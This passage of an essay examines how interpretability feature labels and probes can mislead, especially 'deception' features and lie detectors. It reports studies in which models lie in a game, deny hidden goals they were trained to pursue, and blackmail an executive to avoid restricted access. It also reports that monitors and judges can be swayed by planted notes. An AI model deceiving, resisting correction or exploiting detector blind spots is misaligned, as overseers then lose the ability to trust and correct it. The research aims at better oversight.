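| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The label describes the feature well in English, but readers can't tell from it that the feature may miss Serbian Cyrillic text. Karne suggests that the features work worst on the forms of writing that are rarest in training data.

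The gap between Serbian and the other two languages is probably smaller than it looks, because a feature had to be active in English and Russian to enter the test. Karne points this out, and notes that it doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. The test also used activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier in the sentence could count as a miss.

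Features for more abstract concepts also transfer unevenly between tasks within one language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best ones were right about 80% of the time on the reading questions used to find them. Several did well on equations with a missing variable and a few on questions about celebrities, but they did badly on a set of yes/no questions. The SAEs contained better features for some of these tasks, but the search on the reading questions had missed them.

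Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations with labelled examples, have a similar problem. Heindrich and colleagues found that probes reached about 90% on the original questions but also varied widely elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers built on a single SAE feature often did worse than probes on eight datasets with changes such as a new language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Using probes instead of features may therefore improve accuracy, but the probes still need testing in the setting where people will use them.

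### From web text to agent transcripts

Feature labels usually come from ordinary web text, so they may be misleading when applied to an AI agent's transcript. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading what they return. Its transcript may run to hundreds of pages of instructions, code, error messages and the model's own earlier output. A feature labelled "failure" because it was active on passages about bankruptcies and lost football matches might also be active on every log line containing "FAILED", including lines from tests that are supposed to fail. A chart of the feature over a long task would look like a record of the agent's setbacks, but it would mostly show how often those log lines appeared.

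An SAE trained on web text may also have no feature for what matters in a transcript. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs recover what is common in their training text and may miss things like keeping track of a goal or choosing a tool. They studied an agent, built on a small open model, that tried to click on nonexistent buttons and search boxes in about a third of its 2,071 actions. They found no interpretable features in ready-made SAEs that explained these errors.

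A linear probe did better, predicting many of the invented actions before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But much of this effect disappeared after a minor change to how the prompt listed the available actions. A direction's effect can therefore depend on formatting that has nothing to do with the concept, though the study covers only one model and one type of error, so it can't show how common this is.

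*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on agents' use of tools, describes its own feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. Treating a label this way is sensible until someone has tested it on transcripts.

### Splitting the passages and labelling each half

Schmidt's check on PMLA can be applied to features almost unchanged. He wanted the tools themselves to test topics across dates and other metadata. For a feature with a label from web text, the test would have four steps:

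1. Collect passages that activate the feature from web text and from agent transcripts, in equal numbers and from all bands of activation strength.
2. Have a language model label each half separately, without telling it where the passages come from.
3. Test each label on the other half by detection, using new passages.
4. Mix all the passages, split them at random and repeat the procedure.

Equal numbers matter because a large web sample would outweigh the transcripts. Step 3 is necessary because language models rarely word a label the same way twice. For example, "apologies" and "expressions of regret" would apply to much the same passages. The random split shows how much two labels differ for reasons other than the setting.

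Suppose the label from web text is right on 88% of web passages but only 57% of transcript passages, where guessing would give 50%. If labels from random halves of the passages score about 85% on each other's half, the change of setting explains the drop, and researchers should not use the web label on transcripts. They then have to read the passages to find out whether a broader label would cover both web text and transcripts or the feature is a mixture. They could make the same split by language, by date, by early and late parts of a transcript, or by whether the user, a tool or the model wrote the text.

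Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar when they found that a BERT neuron's top sentences had different themes in different collections. But the check doesn't measure recall, so a feature could miss a third of Serbian sentences and still get the same label in Serbian and English. Detecting those misses requires a test like Karne's.

### SAEs trained twice on the same data

A number called the seed determines the random values an SAE has before training. If SAEs found the features that a network really uses, the seed should hardly matter. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed.

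Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They did this twice, once using the direction each feature adds to the sum and once using the weights that determine when it is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

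Two SAEs from different training runs shared only 42% of their features, and only 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features had good labels. A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.87, but its nearest partner in the second SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A high score therefore does not mean that another training run would find the same feature.

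The best reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features were rarer, and switching them off damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They were also more superficial, with 39% of their labels containing the word "substring", against 11% for stable features.

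The two studies are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller SAEs, and matched only the directions, which is a looser test. They also found that the unstable features, as a group, lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run seems to end with a different set of directions in that region, much as a grid can be drawn at any angle on the same sheet of paper. The concepts represented there may be real even though no single feature for them is.

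More training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The standard SAE with a sparsity penalty had almost none, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a newer design that used about as many features at a time. The amount of data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features strictly matched the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Most of the usual quality scores came close to those of the larger run long before the features did, and labels sometimes scored higher with less data.

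Finding the same feature in several runs is not evidence that its label is right. The feature labelled "references to coffee" that was active on "coffin" could appear in every run, and its label would be wrong each time.

### Splitting and absorption in larger SAEs

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE, much as Goldstone and Underwood chose the number of topics. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that may split, as the number grows, into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. Each new feature is easy to label, but the SAE no longer has a feature for punctuation in general, which the network may well use.

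Features can also merge. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, so only one would need to be active. They also broke down a real SAE's feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E.

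Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead. When they switched that feature off, the model lost much of its tendency to give S as the first letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after they removed the part of its direction that represented S. The "short" feature was therefore representing the first letter of that word in place of the S feature.

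This happens because the sparsity penalty favours one combined direction over two separate ones. "Short" always begins with S, so the SAE loses nothing by building the S into the "short" feature and leaving the S feature inactive.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average rates of up to about 0.35. Splitting need not do much harm, since a researcher can usually find the separate parts and add them up, but absorption leaves gaps in a feature whose label still looks right.

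The jigsaw comparison also works less well for SAEs than for topic models. A topic model assigns every word it receives to some topic, so models with 100 and 150 topics divide up the same words. An SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained, so a larger SAE can contain pieces that a smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 of the larger one's features had no close counterpart in the smaller. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reproducing the activations where that feature was active.

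### Which claims survive

Topics and features can still be useful. Goldstone and Underwood saw the choice between a few broad topics and many narrow ones as the familiar choice between "lumping" and "splitting", and thought that several models gave a richer picture than one. Leask and colleagues advise trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. This position is reasonable, and it affects what people can claim.

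A claim about how well a feature works in practice holds even if no other SAE contains the feature. For example, if a team has measured a feature's precision and recall on agent transcripts, those figures apply to similar transcripts. A modest claim about what a feature's passages have in common also holds, provided someone has read them.

A finding is stronger still if it recurs across several decompositions, as the decline of the language of evidence in PMLA did. To check for this with SAEs, researchers can repeat the analysis with other seeds and sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that researchers can pool the features of several SAEs, keep those that recur most often, and build a new SAE from them that reproduces the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

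No single SAE can supply a complete list of a model's features, because a third of the features appeared in only one of nine runs. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could use such a list to check, for example, that a model will never lie. Likewise, a finding that no deception feature was active during a task applies only to the SAE used. An SAE with another seed or size might have divided deception up differently or included a feature that the first one lacked.

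Surveying the whole model is also much harder with SAE features than with topics. Goldstone and Underwood worried that 500 topics would be too many to browse, and the Llama SAE has 131,000 features. A team that wants to draw conclusions from inactive features would do better to choose a set of features and measure the set's recall on agent transcripts.

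## The difference between mentioning a thing and doing it

Even a coherent and stable feature can have a misleading label, because a word like "deception" can describe a text's subject (it is about deception), its stance (it condemns, excuses or recommends deception) or an act (whoever produces the text is deceiving someone). For example, a newspaper report on a fraud trial is about deception, while a forged invoice is an act of deception that never mentions the subject. For a state such as fear, the equivalent of the act is that the writer is afraid.

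People who cite a "deception" feature in an argument about safety usually need to claim that the feature is active when the model deceives, but the passages used to label it often show only that it is active on text about deception.

### Shared words and opposed views

The WhatEvery1Says project (WE1S) fitted 250 topics to American news articles from about 1989 to 2019 that mention the humanities. The top words of topic 38 include "culture", "heritage", "identity", "diversity" and "multicultural". In the short note *Models tend to elide political differences* (2020), WE1S warned that someone who saw only this list might think the topic celebrated cultural variety. The topic's articles include arguments for a more diverse curriculum, but also a defence of colonialism and pieces from a white nationalist publication. Topic 162 similarly combines attacks on left-wing academics with articles that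 dismiss worries about professors' politics.

Opponents in a debate share a vocabulary, so a method based on co-occurring words puts them in the same topic. If topic 38 became more common, support for multiculturalism could have grown, or opposition to it, or both. A topic can reflect one side's stance when the two sides use different words, as when one writes "estate tax" and the other "death tax". But a writer who quotes "death tax" to mock it adds to the same topic as one who uses it sincerely. The model also ignores word order, so it treats "the minister deceived the press" and "the press deceived the minister" as the same.

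With poems, a topic's top words can mislead readers even about the subject. Rhody (2012), in *Topic Modeling and Figurative Language*, fitted 60 topics to 4,500 poems to study poetry about works of art. The top words of topic 32 begin "night light moon stars", and the model assigns 29% of Anne Sexton's "The Starry Night" to that topic. But the poem describes Van Gogh's painting of a night sky, and Rhody reads that sky as an extended metaphor for two artists' struggle with mental illness. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, cite topic 32 as one that nobody should label "Celestial Phenomena".

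The word list for Topic 2 begins "death life heart dead". The topic accounts for 48% of Paul Laurence Dunbar's "We Wear the Mask", a poem about racial injustice that never uses the word "death". After looking at the poems with the most of this topic, Rhody thought their attitudes to death and loss were too varied for a label like "death, loss, and internal turmoil". She preferred to say that they draw on the language of elegy. This description comes closer to naming an act, since an elegy mourns someone. However, a parody of an elegy would use much the same words, and only a close reading shows what a poem does with them.

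### Five situations that could activate a "deception" feature

Suppose an AI agent has to report on twelve safety tests of a pump, two of which failed. A feature labelled "deception" might be active in any of these situations:

| Situation | Example | Is the text about deception? | Stance on deception | Is the model deceiving anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives | It reports that all twelve tests passed | No | None expressed | Yes |
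| It describes a deceiver | It summarises a news story about an engineer who hid failed tests | Yes | Neutral | No |
| It suspects the user | It reasons that the user may be hiding failed tests | Yes | Wary | No |
| It refuses to deceive | It declines to leave the two failures out of the report | Yes | Opposed | No |
| It reads a paper on deception | It works through a study of how companies conceal faults | Yes | Whatever the paper's is | No |

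A feature that tracks the topic would be active in the last four situations but not in the first, the one a safety team wants to find.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported a pattern like this in *The Secret Agenda*. They had models play the secret leader of the "Fascist" team in a party game. When the other players demanded to know which side the model was on, it could admit the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at a public set of SAEs for Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

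In a second experiment, they compared SAE activations when a model carried out an insider trade with those when it refused. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but the features that differed most had labels that named topics, such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". The prompts also varied in wording, so the separation doesn't show that any feature tracked the wrongdoing.

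### Passages that differ only in the act

To tell the five situations apart, researchers need matched passages, which keep the subject the same and vary the act. Matching only the agent's replies is not enough. If an agent writes "all tests passed" after a log with two failures and again after a log with none, only the first reply is false. But the first log also mentions failures, so a feature for failure would be more active there, as would a feature for false reports.

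Adding two more cases, in which the agent reports two failures, solves this problem. These average activations are invented:

| | Reply: all passed | Reply: two failed |
|---|---|---|
| Log shows no failures | 1 (true) | 5 (false) |
| Log shows two failures | 5 (false) | 9 (true) |

The feature follows mentions of failure rather than falsehood. Its activation averages (5 + 5)/2 = 5 on the two false reports and (1 + 9)/2 = 5 on the two true ones. Someone who looked only at the first column would see it five times as active on the false report as on the true one, and might conclude that it detects lies.

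*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for much of a training set of 163,016 transcripts. In one part, the researchers took conversations with an honest or a deceptive answer, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and "No" is a lie after an honest one, so neither the first answer nor the reply reveals the label by itself.

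Without matched examples, a detector can do very well on ordinary tests while mostly responding to the topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. A pair might contrast spreading a malicious program with analysing it for an authorised investigation.

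The usual measure here is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. At the alarm thresholds Schwarz had set on the broad data, the probes would have blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests.

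The probes responded somewhat to the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much from pair to pair that no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. So the activations contained the information, but a probe could do well on the broad data without using it.

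Varying the topic of the lies isn't enough to show that a probe detects deception either. A common way to train a deception probe is to instruct a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that the resulting direction captures an intent to deceive, because it would apply equally to lies about the size of whales and lies about historical dates. That rules out the topic as the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish an intention to deceive from an instruction to deceive.

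*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) has a formula for how closely the two go together. Let h be the rate at which the model lies when told to be honest, and d the rate at which it lies when told to deceive. If both instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" in this share of cases:

½[(1 − h) + d]

If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the agreement between instruction and behavior is ½(0.95 + 0.60) = 0.775. Labels based on the instruction would therefore misidentify whether the model lied in almost a quarter of the training examples. If the model always obeys, the agreement is 1, and we can't tell from the training data whether a probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lying. On a model's own answers in a game, probes trained this way did not rank actual lies consistently.

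*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated lying from disobedience. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers supplied the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the false answer was the one that followed the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tried scored below chance, so they tended to rate the false answer as more truthful. The exception was a probe that got ordinary cases backwards.

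Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included true answers that broke an instruction. It scored perfectly on this test, as they had designed it to, but it also reached an AUROC of 0.98 on falsehoods from role-play, better than the older probes. They expect that probes follow other, still unidentified, misleading signals.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Matched passages can also show that a component responds to more than words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. To get a direction for an emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that also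 appear in emotionally neutral text.

In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller. The higher dose is life-threatening. The two messages differ by one digit and neither mentions fear, but the "terrified" direction was more active in the model's later layers for the higher dose. Similarly, when a user wrote about *not* feeling an emotion, early layers responded to the emotion word much as if the user did feel it, while later layers did not. A topic model would treat the messages in each pair as almost the same document.

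The user who took 8,000 milligrams is cheerful, so the "terrified" direction doesn't represent the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to understanding the text at that point and predicting what comes next. They also derived directions from dialogues and found one set for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or to the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation. The directions were much the same when the speakers were two people with generic names.

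One transcript shows how this affects a label. An early version of the model plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to restrict its access and that he is having an affair. The "desperate" direction rises sharply when the model reads an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair private, and is highly active again when the model notes that it has seven minutes left and decides on blackmail. A chart of the direction would show both peaks, but not that the first belongs to a character in an email and the second comes while the model is planning its own action.

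Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could read even when a speaker was hiding the emotion or talking about something else. Their probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, depending on the type of scenario, against about 7% by chance. But it was only weakly active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so they suspected that it had learned quirks of the training data. The absence of a "desperate" signal at some point in a transcript is therefore weak evidence about the Assistant's state over the whole task.

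Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the directions represent emotions or only the kinds of situation that go with them.

### When a component helps to produce the act

Unlike a topic, a component can help produce the model's output, so its label may describe something the model does and not only something the text mentions. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Consistent with this, Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model blackmail more often.

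An actor can use the same knowledge of desperation to play a desperate man and to recognise one in the audience. Likewise, a component may contribute to an act and still be active when the model only reads about it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it don't always go together. A component's activation is evidence of an act only if the component is much more active when the model performs the act than when it writes about it.

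Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to showing this for lies. They used models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it, so only its denial was a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts contain no clue about which denial was the lie. A probe that read activations from several layers distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

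The two models were trained differently, which might have affected their activations in other ways. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the same model's denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others.

These results are good evidence that activations can contain information about an act that the text doesn't reveal. They don't support the label of any particular SAE feature, because the probe was trained on a large set of labelled lies, whereas a feature labelled from its top passages has not had to distinguish lies from true statements. A simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie, which produced a median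 AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have a learned response, much as an opossum plays dead. A model that plays a deceptive character may just be following instructions. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation, including what the model believes, and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

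Role-play is especially hard to classify. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false claim by a conspiracy-theorist character as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because the user sees the same falsehood either way. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it is in its free-tier role. An auditor who questioned this model only as a free user would probably have heard a denial that the probe didn't flag, and missed the goal.

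## Confirmation bias and what the reader adds to a list

Imagine a feature whose top five passages describe a poker game, a surprise party, a sealed bid, a locked diary and a job interview. A safety researcher might label it "deception", although "keeping information private" fits at least as well. Several kinds of error can lead to a bad label or make a set of labels look better than it is:

- Apophenia is seeing a meaningful pattern in items that have none, as people see animals in clouds. If the feature is active on these passages for no common reason, any theme that a reader finds in them is apophenia.
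- Confirmation bias is preferring the readings and evidence that fit what one already expects. The passages may well have a theme in common, but a researcher who is looking for deception is likely to settle on that one.
- Anchoring on a salient word means starting from one word that stands out and fitting the rest to it. A reader with no expectations might notice "bluff" in the poker passage and then read the diary and the interview as bluffs too.
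- Selective reporting happens after the labelling. A researcher who labels 200 features and publishes the ten clearest gives a false impression of the other 190, even if all ten labels are right.

### Shadrova's argument

Shadrova argues that topic models are prone to apophenia and confirmation bias, for three reasons:

- Interpreters construct topics and do not extract them from the text.
- Many different models fit the same corpus, and nobody can compare more than a few of them.
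- Scholars usually have no outside fact that would correct a bad reading.

Shadrova uses the sentence "The King died and then the Queen died" to show that interpreters construct topics. A linguist might identify its topics as the King and the Queen, a literary scholar might call its theme grief, and a social scientist might classify it under royalty. Each answer depends on the discipline's categories as well as on the words.

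This is convincing, but it doesn't make every label equally good. All three answers fit the sentence, but "farming" would not. Shadrova also cites a study by Gillings and Hardie, who compared labels based on topic lists with a close reading of the same news articles. Only one of the twenty topics matched. Some mismatches were small, such as "wildlife" versus "endangered or extinct wildlife". But one topic was labelled "community" from the list and "terrorism" from the close reading, and a difference between disciplines hardly explains that.

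Shadrova begins by counting the possible models. If a scholar tries five numbers of topics between 100 and 200, and the program can start from any of 10,000 words, there are 50,000 possible models. Comparing just 50 of them with one another takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons and leaves 99.9% of the models unexamined.

The number of possible topic models proves little by itself, because many of them may be nearly alike. Goldstone and Underwood saw only slight differences between runs with the same number of topics. But Shadrova cites a model of more than 3,000 German court decisions that changed massively when researchers added ten texts. The more serious problem is that the scholar chooses which model to use. The usual advice is to try different numbers of topics until the result seems coherent, and a scholar who follows it may stop at the model that best fits her expectations. Researchers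 have the same freedom when they choose the size, layer and seed of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

The lack of outside facts is a problem for scholarship but, as Shadrova concedes, not for applied uses. Even scholarship has some checks. Shadrova accepts that a historian could easily correct a model that links whaling to unrelated trade, but worries more about obscure subjects.

How much a feature's label gets corrected depends on how the feature is used. A company that filters spam with a mislabelled feature will soon hear from users whose messages have disappeared. If it cites an inactive "deception" feature in a safety report as evidence that a model is honest, it may learn that the label was wrong only when someone detects the model's deception by another method. But unlike historians, who can't create more articles from 1950, interpretability researchers can create new test cases, for example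 by getting a model to lie under controlled conditions. They can therefore correct many bad labels if they are willing to do the work.

Even if all of Shadrova's premises hold, they show only that little prevents a biased reading. Researchers have to observe people reading topics to find out how they interpret them.

### How 36 people read 15 topics

Hingmire and colleagues fitted 50 topics to each of three corpora: papers on computational linguistics, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and Stack Overflow posts about software design. They chose five topics from each corpus and recruited 12, 14 and 10 people respectively to label them. Each person saw the 25 most probable words of each of the five topics, in order but without the probabilities. For each topic, they wrote a label, explained it, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with ten statements, such as "Others will have similar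 interpretations". The participants wrote 180 labels in total.

One Senate topic begins with "freedom religious american history rights" and has "cuba" as its fifteenth word. A participant who started from the first two words chose the label "Religious Freedom in American Government" and wondered whether the Cuban words belonged there. Another started from "cuban", "war" and "freedom" and chose "Spanish-American War", but reported less confidence because the words about religion didn't fit. That war took place in 1898, and the participants knew the dates of the speeches. Other labels for the same list included "The cuban missile crisis in America", "American Greatness" and "Random".

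Hingmire and colleagues attribute such differences to anchoring. In their theory, a reader forms a first idea from a few words that stand out because they are familiar, memorable or near the top, then adjusts it to fit the rest. Readers with different anchors end up with different labels. One participant named a topic "Logical entailment" after its first two words and might have chosen "NLI" (natural language inference) if that term had been at the top. Another said the order made little difference for the same topic, so shuffling the words would not remove every anchor.

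Current events affected the labels too. The study took place in spring 2024, and some participants thought a topic containing "russia" and "ukraine" was about the war then in the news. One mentioned NATO, which is not on the list. These readings may be partly right, since Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, but the participants were drawing on events that happened after the speeches.

The researchers also measured how consistently people rated each topic by estimating how similar the average ratings would be with a different group of participants. A score of 1 is perfect. Consistency was poor or moderate for 8 of the 15 topics. It was lowest for the freedom topic, at 0.45, and highest for a topic about student loans, at 0.96, where 13 of the 14 labels mentioned loans, debt or financial aid.

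Those values are for the average of 14 people. A standard formula converts them into the reliability of one person's ratings:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of people. For the freedom topic, r = 0.45 / (14 − 13 × 0.45), or about 0.06. For the student loans topic, r is about 0.63. One person's ratings of the freedom topic therefore barely predict anyone else's.

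Participants were more confident about topics that seemed coherent. Across the 15 topics, the average rating for "The words of this topic have a connected meaning" correlated at 0.82 with the rating for whether a participant's label would stay the same later. Hingmire and colleagues did not score the labels against the documents, so the study can't show how often confident readers were wrong.

Readers can also add knowledge to a list. Hingmire and colleagues criticise a 2008 study by Hall, Jurafsky and Manning for naming a topic "Categorial Grammar" when neither word is among its top ten: "proof formula graph logic calculus axioms axiom theorem proofs lambek". Joachim Lambek was a mathematician whose calculus is a well-known form of categorial grammar. A specialist could recognise the subject from his name, while most people would call the topic "logic". The label may well be right, but it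 relies heavily on the tenth word, and someone would have to read the papers themselves to be sure.

Two other labels from the 2008 study, "Classical MT" and "Statistical MT" (machine translation), raise a bigger problem. According to Hingmire and colleagues, Hall and his co-authors used these names to claim that the field had gone through a paradigm shift, but did not explain how they chose them.

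### Whether a language model removes the bias

A language model that labels features in bulk has one advantage over a person with a theory: it writes the labels before anyone has asked about deception, so the question can't influence them. But the model is prompted to describe what the passages have in common, and it will usually give an answer even if they share nothing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability experts to check labels that three language models wrote for 16,384 features of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The experts estimated that 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. They estimated that for another 43% to 46%, the passages had no coherent pattern, so a label that names a single theme for them is a machine counterpart of apophenia. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by automated scores alone, 58% of the features without a pattern counted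 as well explained.

These percentages are rough. Each expert put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest, often wrongly. The 58% comes from a comparison with labels that one of the paper's authors wrote with a language model's help. Some of the features may also be mixtures of two or more patterns. Null models can measure how often a labelling model finds a theme in pure noise.

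*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports many labelling errors. The researchers trained models to describe features and examined 100 descriptions that had scored badly against existing automated labels. The existing label was at fault in 43.5% of cases, and in another 11% the model acting as judge had wrongly rejected the description. Because the researchers examined only low-scoring descriptions, the overall share of bad labels could be much lower.

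Language models are also open to suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, using tools to gather their own evidence. A single false note from a supposed authority still overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. Some judges reached the right conclusion but then followed the note, while others stopped gathering evidence at the first sign of support for it. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it. The experiment didn't involve feature labels, but a prompt like "check whether this feature represents deception" contains a similar hint.

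Getting labels from a second model doesn't help when both models' labels leave out the same thing. Karne repeated the test on Serbian sentences with labels from Gemini Flash Lite instead of Claude Sonnet, and the pattern of misses was the same. Neither model's labels indicated that the features worked less well in Serbian.

A model's rating can also hide disagreement between people. Hingmire and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, rate how closely the words of each topic were related. The freedom topic got the top score of 3 every time, while the student loans topic averaged 2.2 when the prompt did not describe the corpus.

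### Looking for one feature among a million

The public SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 contain about a million features across 32 layers. Suppose a team has ten transcripts in which the model deceives someone and ten in which it is honest, and looks for a feature that is more active on every deceptive transcript than on any honest one.

This sounds like a demanding test. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten transcripts out of 20, and for a feature that has nothing to do with deception, each is equally likely to be the top ten. The chance that such a feature passes is therefore 1 in 184,756. Among a million unrelated features, the expected number that pass is:

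1,000,000 / 184,756 ≈ 5.4

If the features are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − e^(−5.4), or more than 99%. The team will almost certainly find a "deception" feature even if the SAEs don't contain one.

Many real features would be inactive on all 20 transcripts, so fewer would match by chance. But real searches are rarely this strict. The team might accept a feature that gets nine out of ten transcripts right, or go on to look for "lying", "fraud" and "concealment". It would then read the top passages for the remaining candidates and choose the feature that sounds most like deception, and confirmation bias could affect that choice too.

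With more transcripts, an unrelated feature soon becomes very unlikely to pass by chance. With 20 of each kind, there are about 138 billion ways to fill the top half. But more transcripts don't rule out features that track some other difference between the two sets, such as an instruction to lie or the length of the replies, and a larger SAE has more of these features.

Searching the labels for the word "deception" is even easier, but a match is weak evidence, since a large SAE is likely to have features for the topic of deception whether or not the model ever deceives anyone. Starting with a list of labels can still be an efficient way to find candidates. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) drew up possible labels from books that a model had written, used them to search 82,944 features, and followed the search with a validation step, which any search of this size needs.

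### Remedies and their costs

Selective reporting is the easiest problem to fix. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that one example is "fairly clean", chosen because few features were active on it, and also gives a random sample of feature labels. Researchers should also report what they left out. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study of where one language model outperforms another, a model checked each label a second time. The researchers then rewrote slightly inaccurate labels by hand and discarded the features they couldn't label. These changes make the tool more useful, but readers can't judge how often features make sense unless they know how many were discarded.

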